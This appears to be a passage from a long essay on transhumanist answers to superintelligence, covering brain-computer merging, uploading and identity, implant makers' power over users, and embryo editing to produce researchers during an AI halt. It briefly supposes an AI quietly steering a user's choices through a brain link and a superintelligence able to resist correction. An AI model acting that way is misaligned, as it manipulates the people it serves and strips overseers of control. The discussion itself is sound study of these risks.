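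Another risk is that the AI would decide what the user wants as well as how to get it. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says that fast interfaces will benefit from AI that can "interpret intent" and work with "limited and noisy signals". A 200-word email carries about 1,000 bits. If an AI drafts 1,024 versions and the user's brain signals pick one, she has contributed 10 bits, or about 1 per cent of the total. She might be delighted with the email. But if the AI gradually shaped which versions she saw, she would have trouble noticing, especially if its suggestions felt like her own ideas, as Musk hopes they would with a close link.

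### Whether the person survives

David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, accepts that a biological brain would slow a merged person down. In "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), he lists four possible futures for humans in a world with superintelligent machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He thinks people who want to match the machines will probably have to give up their biological core altogether, so integration leads to uploading. An uploaded mind could run a thousand times faster, so the woman in the example above would no longer keep others waiting.

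Susan Schneider, also a philosopher, thinks such a person might be dead. In a 2019 article in the *Financial Times*, she borrows a scenario from the science-fiction writer Greg Egan in which doctors put a device called a jewel in every baby's head. The jewel monitors the brain and learns to imitate it. By adulthood, its thoughts match the brain's perfectly, and people have their brains removed so the jewel can take over. Schneider argues that the jewel was never the person, because the person's brain and consciousness existed alongside it the whole time. Removing the brain doesn't move the person into the jewel, so the patient unknowingly kills herself.

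Chalmers takes copying seriously as a problem too. If a scan creates an upload and leaves the original alive, he finds it natural to say that the original is still the person and the upload is someone else. His case for survival is strongest when the change is gradual. Suppose surgeons replace 1 per cent of a man's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job:

1. Each month, the man after the operation is the same person as the man before it.
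2. If that is true every month, the man after 100 months is the man who started.
3. So he survives as a fully artificial system.

Someone who denies that the man survives has to say when he died. Chalmers also argues that the man's consciousness is unlikely to fade along the way. If it did, he would insist that he still saw bright colours while experiencing almost nothing, even though his mind otherwise worked perfectly. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a rational person could be so wrong about his own experience.

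Schneider replies, in effect, that nobody knows whether a chip can be conscious. She is happy for AI to supplement a brain, but warns that replacing healthy brain tissue could at some point end the person's life. Surgeons couldn't find out by asking the patient, because circuits that did exactly the same job as his neurons would make him say he felt fine whether or not he was still conscious. If Schneider is right, millions of people could have the procedure without any sign that something had gone wrong.

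Uploading might not be enough to keep up with a superintelligence. Chalmers's argument covers replacements that leave the mind working as before, and an ordinary human mind might still not understand what a superintelligence understands, even if it ran very fast. The uploaded person would also need to redesign herself. That brings back the problem of Nadia's yearly dose, in which a series of small changes, each acceptable at the time, added up to one she would have refused.

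Schneider's objection mostly doesn't apply to a brain-computer interface that leaves the brain intact. But because the slow biological brain stays in place, the version of merging that is safest for the person also helps her least in keeping up with AI.

### Whoever can switch off the device

An implant also makes its user depend on the company that maintains it. Second Sight, a Californian company, made an implant that gave some blind people a crude form of vision. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2022 that more than 350 people had the company's devices in their eyes when it stopped supporting the technology. It had abandoned the product in 2019 and nearly gone out of business the following year. When one user, Jeroen Perk, broke the processor he wore outside his body, the company couldn't repair it, and he had no artificial vision until he found a spare elsewhere.

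Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, had a brain implant that warned her when a seizure was likely. She told researchers that she and the device had become one. If any patient had merged with a machine in the sense that Musk describes, she had. But when NeuroVista, the implant's maker, couldn't find investors and ran out of money, surgeons removed the device against her wishes, even though she and her husband had tried to buy it.

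Both companies were small. A rich one might look after its users for decades, which would protect them from the effects of a bankruptcy, but it would still have power over them. Noland Arbaugh, who became Neuralink's first patient in January 2024, soon lost much of his control of the cursor because most of the implant's threads had slipped out of place. Engineers restored his control by rewriting the software. He had good reason to be grateful, but the episode also showed how much a company can change for a user through software alone.

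A person who uses an implant to think is more vulnerable than someone who uses one to move a cursor. The company that owns the implant could raise the price, change how the AI advises her or cut her off. In Pettit's sense, the company would dominate her even if it never used this power. Altman runs OpenAI and co-founded Merge Labs, and the two companies plan to develop AI models together. The same few people could therefore influence both the brain-computer link and the AI it connects to, so someone who merged to avoid depending on a superintelligence might depend on its manufacturer instead.

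People already rely on companies for pacemakers and electricity, and laws make that reliance tolerable. Governments could require implant makers to set aside money for long-term support, publish their designs if the company fails, and let users switch to another supplier. Such rules would help with a BCI, but uploading would need much stronger ones, because whoever ran the computer could pause, copy, edit or delete the person herself. Torres asks who would own the computers that run digital minds, and advocates of uploading need to answer that question.

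### Who would be allowed to merge

Torres also doubts that most people would get the chance, writing that the technology billionaires "will never permit the masses to join them". This is a guess about their motives, and the companies say the opposite. Merge Labs wants as many people as possible to use its device, and Musk told Wait But Why that everyone who wanted an AI extension could have one. He also told Axios, in an interview it reported in *Elon Musk*, that he hoped for a "democratization of intelligence", so that governments and large corporations wouldn't have a monopoly. Companies also usually make more money by selling to the masses than by excluding them.

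A delay could matter more than a refusal, however. Core Memory estimates that making enough of a suitable gene therapy for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Prices might fall within ten years, as Sandberg expects of enhancements in general. But if merging let people think a thousand times faster, the first users would do ten thousand years of thinking while everyone else waited. Musk's idea that billions of linked people would keep one another in check depends on their all merging at about the same time. If merging makes people think only slightly faster, as the evidence on human thought suggests, the delay is harmless, but merging also doesn't let them keep up with AI.

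Cheap devices would create a different kind of pressure. Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) describes investors who expect people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. An employee whose colleagues all had implants would be in the same position as the one who refused the concentration drug, except that an implant would take surgery to remove.

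## Enhancing people before building superintelligence

People who merge with AI still have to keep up with it. Some transhumanists would rather have governments halt or slow AI development and use the time to make people more capable. These enhanced people might then work out how to align a superintelligence. The main aim is human survival. An aligned superintelligence might still dominate people in Sparrow's sense, but enhanced people might find a way to prevent that too.

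### From Vinge to the Berkeley Genomics Project

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called routes to superhuman intelligence that start from people "intelligence amplification". Most of his examples combined people with computers, such as chess teams made up of a player and a program. He thought intelligence amplification was probably easier to achieve than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making a mind.

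Vinge had hoped that amplifying people would be safer as well, but he couldn't convince himself. One reader of his draft warned that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans evolved through deadly competition, so a machine built from scratch might turn out kinder than an amplified person. He also didn't think amplification would delay superhuman machines. If a government banned them, he argued, somebody else would get them first.

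Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think a ban has to come first. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say enhanced researchers would need years or decades and so couldn't win a race against the AI companies. They regard enhancement as the most promising of several things to try after a halt, and invite people who dislike it to support the halt anyway. To carry out the halt, Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) proposed that governments shut down the largest computer clusters, track sales of AI chips, and keep lowering the limit on computing power as training methods became more efficient.

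The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent seven years at MIRI working on the problem of superintelligence. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026), he concluded that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to solve it. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to make the case for editing human embryos. Mother Jones (2026) reports that some of the billionaires who financed the AI boom have put money into the idea.

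The proposal rests on four claims:

1. Aligning a superintelligence is too hard for the researchers alive today.
2. Much abler people would have a good chance of doing it.
3. Enhancement can produce such people.
4. A halt to AI development can last until they have grown up and done the work.

### Whether abler people would succeed

Yudkowsky and Soares think people can solve alignment in principle, but they worry that researchers can't yet tell a real solution from one that only seems to work. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who often felt sure they were close to making gold. Alchemists survived being wrong, but researchers who are wrong about superintelligence may not get another chance.

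Seven years of failure by one mathematician, or by one small institute, is weak evidence that a problem is beyond everyone. A long halt would also give ordinary researchers decades to work on it, so the first claim must be that they would fail even with the extra time. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Benson-Tilsen says that the philosophical problems are probably beyond the present population even with some decades available, though the only known way to test this is to try to solve them.

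Many AI researchers hope to have AI solve the problem instead, as in Plan A of *AI 2040*. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve a problem the best humans can't would itself be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, but no comparable method can verify that an AI will stay friendly once it can resist correction.

Advocates of enhancing people first expect that people somewhat more intelligent than Einstein would notice their own rationalisations and stop believing in ideas that won't work. As evidence, they cite Einstein's discovery of general relativity, which he reached mostly by thinking hard, from very little data. But Isaac Newton, who was probably as gifted, spent decades on alchemy. So although great ability clearly helps people find deep truths, it may not protect them from serious mistakes.

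Other people would also need a way to tell whether the enhanced researchers had succeeded. If ordinary experts can't recognise a correct solution, governments would have to rely on the researchers' word when deciding whether to end the halt. The researchers could partly address this by making hundreds of predictions in other difficult fields where results come in quickly. A near-perfect record would be a reason to trust their judgment, though it wouldn't prove that their judgment extended to superintelligence.

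Yudkowsky and Soares find enhanced people easier to trust than AI because they would have the same kind of brain and the same basic emotions as everyone else. The AI researcher Beren Millidge disagrees. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* quotes Millidge's claim that amplifying human intelligence has "a deeper and more intractable alignment problem than AI alignment". Millidge thinks people miss this because they assume humans and their enhanced descendants have special access to human values.

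Which of them is right depends largely on the size of the change. A child with 30 extra IQ points would resemble existing gifted people, who are not noticeably more dangerous than others. We have no experience with intelligence beyond the present human range. Yudkowsky and Soares want only modest enhancement, done slowly, in visibly altruistic people who work in a well-designed institution. Even with these limits, they accept that a power grab is a reasonable worry.

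### Making the people

Benson-Tilsen originally aimed for many people 7 SD above average, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach on a bell curve. He estimates that the genetic scores available in 2024 could support a gain of about 50 IQ points, less than half his original target. In later writing, he treats gains of 30 to 50 points as large enough to matter.

Even those gains depend on a problem that biologists haven't solved. A cell's *epigenetic state* is the set of chemical marks that control which of its genes are active. Eggs and sperm have a special pattern of these marks, which a healthy embryo needs. Scientists could edit hundreds of variants in a stem cell, but they don't fully know which marks it would then need or how to put them in place. Benson-Tilsen calls this the main bottleneck.

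Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and adults can consent. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join a project to enhance adults if somebody started one on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without such a project, he doubts that adult methods would be faster than embryo methods. His *FAQ* on whether AI is coming too soon for embryo methods explains why. Researchers can already study billions of living people to learn which genetic variants go with higher intelligence. A researcher who tries a new brain treatment on one volunteer waits perhaps a year for a single result. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe, but not whether it would make a person better at philosophy. This is a fair account of why the research is slow, though one lucky discovery about adult brains could prove it wrong.

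Relying on embryos gives up the original transhumanist ideal of choosing one's own traits, and many of the adults who waited would be old or dead before the children finished their work on alignment. The children would also grow up knowing that some people had wanted them to exist so that they could save humanity, a much heavier expectation than the musical career Clara's parents had in mind. It would be unfair to force them to do this work, so the plan needs enough children for some to choose it.

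The *FAQ* gives another reason for wanting many parents to use the technology. Benson-Tilsen expects wisdom, sanity and persistence to be even harder to increase than intelligence, but he hopes that if enough children are born this way, some will have those qualities by chance.

### How long the halt would have to last

The timetable below shows what the fourth claim requires. If 10,000 enhanced children are eventually born each year and one in fifty chooses to work on alignment, five years of births would supply 1,000 researchers. The dates are illustrative. One schedule assumes luck and haste, and the other leaves time to check the first children's health.

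| Stage | Fast schedule | Cautious schedule |
|---|---|---|
| The technique is ready | 2030 | 2036 |
| First births | 2031 | 2037 |
| 10,000 births a year begin | 2032 | 2043 |
| Those children start research | 2052, aged 20 | 2066, aged 23 |
| 1,000 of them work on alignment | 2056 | 2070 |
| They solve it | 2061, after five years | 2080, after ten |

The halt would have to last about 35 years on the fast schedule and 54 on the cautious one. Speeding up the laboratory work would save only a few years, because most of the time is needed for children to grow up and be educated. A child born at the start of Plan A's delay, in 2030, would be ten when it ended in 2040.

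Benson-Tilsen accepts that embryo methods are almost useless if AI that can take over the world arrives within 15 years. A commenter on *New cause area*, his March 2026 appeal for funding, called time "the biggest logical hurdle" and thought an enhanced child would need 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. Benson-Tilsen's reply assumes a fixed chance each year that someone builds a superintelligence that kills everyone, until enhanced people solve the problem and the danger ends. Starting work sooner might bring that date forward from year 50 to year 40. The *FAQ* calculates the effect for yearly chances of 10 and 5 per cent, and the last row adds a case in which a halt has reduced the chance to 1 per cent.

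| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Humanity survives to year 40 | To year 50 | Benefit of finishing ten years sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1 percentage point |
| 5% | 13% | 8% | 5 points |
| 1% | 67% | 61% | 6 points |

Benson-Tilsen is right that raising the chance of saving everyone by even 1 percentage point would be worth a great deal. But in the first two rows, humanity almost certainly dies before the children can help. Cutting the yearly chance from 5 per cent to 1 per cent does far more good than finishing a decade early, so the halt matters much more than the enhancement.

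He agrees that a halt is the top priority, but adds that people then need a plan for using the time. If governments hold AI back for thirty years and nobody is closer to solving alignment, they have only postponed the danger. He writes in *New cause area* that "you still need an out", meaning a way to end the danger for good.

He also thinks that AI is less likely to arrive soon than many people assume, because today's models get most of their skill from human examples and the most important research isn't limited by coding. METR's finding that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic counts against this, although it concerns well-defined tasks. If he is wrong, only a halt could keep the yearly risk as low as his plan requires.

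### The exchange over AI 2040

*AI 2040* describes several alternatives to Plan A, including Plan S, an indefinite halt to advanced AI. When the scenario appeared in July 2026, a reader asked why Plan S didn't include human intelligence enhancement. Kokotajlo's doubts about brain–computer interfaces don't apply to embryo methods. The participant who had given up hope of quickly editing adults' genes argued that embryo engineering belonged in any scenario that lasts as long as Plan S.

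Kokotajlo's co-author Thomas Larsen (2026) had partly allowed for this in *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research that appeared the day after the scenario. He says that different versions of Plan S could set different conditions for restarting AI, such as enhanced intelligence, progress on alignment, lie detectors and uploaded humans. He also says that nobody has worked out the rival plans in nearly as much detail as Plan A.

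The reply about embryo methods is sound if the halt lasts forty years, but weak if it lasts ten. Another participant in the discussion, who preferred restricting the supply of chips, guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. That is still less time than the fast schedule needs, though the first few hundred enhanced people might be at university by the end of that period.

### Bostrom on speeding up both sides

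More capable people might also build AI faster. In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks readers to imagine a "universal accelerator" that speeds up everything. It would make no difference, because every event would happen in the same order as before. Enhancement helps only if it speeds up work on controlling AI more than work on building it.

Suppose AI will arrive in 30 years and a solution to alignment in 45. If enhancement doubles the speed of research on both, AI arrives in 15 years and the solution comes seven and a half years too late. If enhancement instead makes AI research one and a half times as fast and alignment research three times as fast, AI arrives in 20 years and the solution in 15.

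Bostrom thinks the effect of cognitive enhancement depends on the kind of problem people face. Some problems require experience. If a new weapon gave every future war a one-in-ten chance of ending civilisation, countries would need time to learn to live in peace, and greater intelligence couldn't fully replace that time. He thinks controlling a superintelligence depends more on foresight and theory, since nobody can practise on an intelligence explosion. A more intelligent population would also be more likely to see the danger early. Pocket's *The Case for Radically Enhancing Humanity* quotes him as finding "a strong prima facie case" for pursuing cognitive enhancement.

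Bostrom's distinction between *state risks* and *step risks* helps in judging the risk of delaying superintelligence. A state risk, such as nuclear war, grows with the time people spend exposed to it. A step risk comes with a particular change, such as the arrival of superintelligence, and depends on how well people have prepared. He thought a ten-year delay would add little state risk, but a fifty-year delay would add more. If other disasters have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of destroying humanity, the total risk over fifty years is almost 5 per cent.

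The order in which technologies arrive matters for the same reason. Bostrom argues that a well-built superintelligence could protect people from dangerous nanotechnology, while nanotechnology couldn't protect them from superintelligence. That favours building superintelligence first, unless waiting would make it safer. He gives several reasons to think it would, chiefly that waiting allows more time to solve the control problem.

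Benson-Tilsen has argued both sides of the question. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), posted as "tsvibt", he applies the reversal test to human intelligence amplification (HIA). He argues that making people less intelligent wouldn't lower the risk of extinction and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one, so raising it would probably lower the risk. But a critic can reject his first premise. A species too dull to build computers would face no danger from AI, so a somewhat duller humanity might be safer from this threat.

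His other arguments are better. If millions of gifted people were curing diseases, there would be less reason to risk building superintelligence. More capable AI researchers might also see the danger sooner, since few of them want to die, although he admits that very intelligent people can talk themselves into false beliefs.

*HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) gives the case against enhancing people first. It divides AI research into "Red" work, which trains ever larger systems on known methods, and "Blue" work, which looks for new ideas. Governments can find the giant data centres used for Red work, but Blue work is harder to detect because it needs little more than ordinary computers and conversation. Blue work also depends most on difficult ideas, so it would gain most from enhanced minds. Regulation depends more on patient explanation and negotiation, which greater intelligence speeds up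 less. Enhanced people might therefore help AI research advance faster than regulation. Many clever people already choose AI because it is interesting and well paid, and enhanced children might do the same.

He assumes the technology would be open to everyone, because he thinks restricting it to good people would be impractical and wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares instead imagine a carefully chosen team. Choosing a team would make enhanced people less likely to work on the wrong thing, but it would give more power to fewer people, as Vinge's reader feared.

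### Whether moral enhancement must come first

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that making people cleverer without also making them better could be disastrous. They developed the argument in their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. It is easier to do great harm than great good. Anyone with a car could kill several people today, but few will get the chance to save several.
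2. As science advances, smaller groups gain the power to do greater harm, until a few people could end civilisation.
3. Cognitive enhancement would speed up that advance and give more people the ability to misuse it.
4. Human moral feelings evolved in small groups, so people care too little about strangers and future generations.
5. People should therefore improve their moral motives before, or at least along with, their intelligence.

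Persson and Savulescu think altruism and a sense of fairness have a biological basis that drugs or genetic changes might one day strengthen. They argue that if such treatments proved safe and effective, governments should probably make them compulsory, as they do education.

Benson-Tilsen draws the opposite conclusion from the same asymmetry. He argues that good outcomes depend more on new ideas because they are harder to achieve, so extra intelligence helps good projects more than bad ones. Each argument holds for a different kind of harm. If people can already commit an atrocity with today's knowledge, greater intelligence adds little to the danger and may help others prevent it. If the atrocity requires rare expertise, such as the expertise needed to design a new virus, wider enhancement gives more people the means to commit it.

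The philosopher John Harris, who strongly supports cognitive enhancement, objected in a 2011 article, "Moral Enhancement and Freedom". He borrowed a line from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made humans able to stand, "though free to fall". Harris argued that there is no virtue in doing what one can't help doing, so a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would destroy the freedom that gives good conduct its value. He also thought people need to reason about what is right, because if a drug made a man incapable of violence, he might be unable to stop a murderer.

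Persson and Savulescu replied that a person who already has strong sympathy for others isn't less free than a callous one. Moral enhancement could give the callous person the same motives and leave every choice open. This is a good answer for a mild treatment, but they went further and imagined a "God Machine" that reads everyone's thoughts and changes the mind of anyone about to commit a serious crime. They accepted that the machine would take away some freedom, but thought preventing terrible harm could be worth the loss.

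The God Machine has the kind of power that makes Sparrow fear a benevolent superintelligence. Compulsory moral enhancement also conflicts with morphological freedom, because the right, as Sandberg describes it, protects people who refuse to change. A voluntary scheme would avoid both problems, but the people most likely to misuse their intelligence might be the least likely to volunteer.

No one has a treatment that reliably makes people more moral. A well-known 2005 experiment suggested that the hormone oxytocin made people more trusting, but a larger 2020 replication found no overall effect. Even a treatment that did increase trust might only make people easier to cheat. If moral enhancement has to come first, the timetable gets longer still. For a small research team, it may be enough to choose people with a long record of honesty and divide power among them.

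### The price of waiting

If a superintelligence could prevent every death, a 35-year halt would result in about 2.1 billion preventable deaths, equal to roughly a quarter of the number of people now alive. On the assumptions used earlier for a ten-year delay, someone who counts only people now alive should accept the halt if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 25 percentage points. Yudkowsky would easily accept it on this basis, but someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent would refuse.

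In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a companion essay to the book, Yudkowsky says that a rogue superintelligence would also kill the people who would supposedly die because of a delay. During a delay, medical research could continue with help from AI designed for narrow tasks. He also recommends preserving the brains of people who die, so that later medicine might revive them. No one has ever revived a preserved human brain, so the hope is slim, but medical research already saves lives. He adds that nobody has asked the sick whether they want to endanger their families for the chance of a cure.

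A halt might also collapse before the children grow up. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, a supporter of Plan S suggested dismantling the factories that make advanced chips, so that a race couldn't restart quickly. One of the scenario's authors thought this might be as good as Plan A, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips could be only a few years from superintelligence by 2040, while AI was frozen everywhere else and governments were still negotiating. Others feared that someone would find a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware, which chip controls couldn't stop.

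Supporters of a halt can answer that even a halt that eventually breaks down gives researchers extra years, and that racing ahead offers no better protection. But if it broke down after twenty years, the enhanced children would still be in school or university, and the problem of superintelligence would remain unsolved. A treatment that worked in adults would be useful insurance against that, even if it raised intelligence much less.

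The remaining objection is that AI may be the quickest way to enhance people safely. It could search for combinations of genes, predict side effects, or find a treatment for adults that human researchers would take decades to discover. A halt might therefore delay the enhancements it was meant to allow time for. Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this by supporting AI built specifically for biotechnology, and Yudkowsky has suggested exempting such systems from a ban if developers don't train them on text from the internet. How well this approach works depends on how general an AI has to be to understand the brain. People can have both the halt and the faster research if a specialised system is enough, but if the work needs something close to a superintelligence, they would have to build the dangerous system before they had the enhancements meant to help them make it safe.
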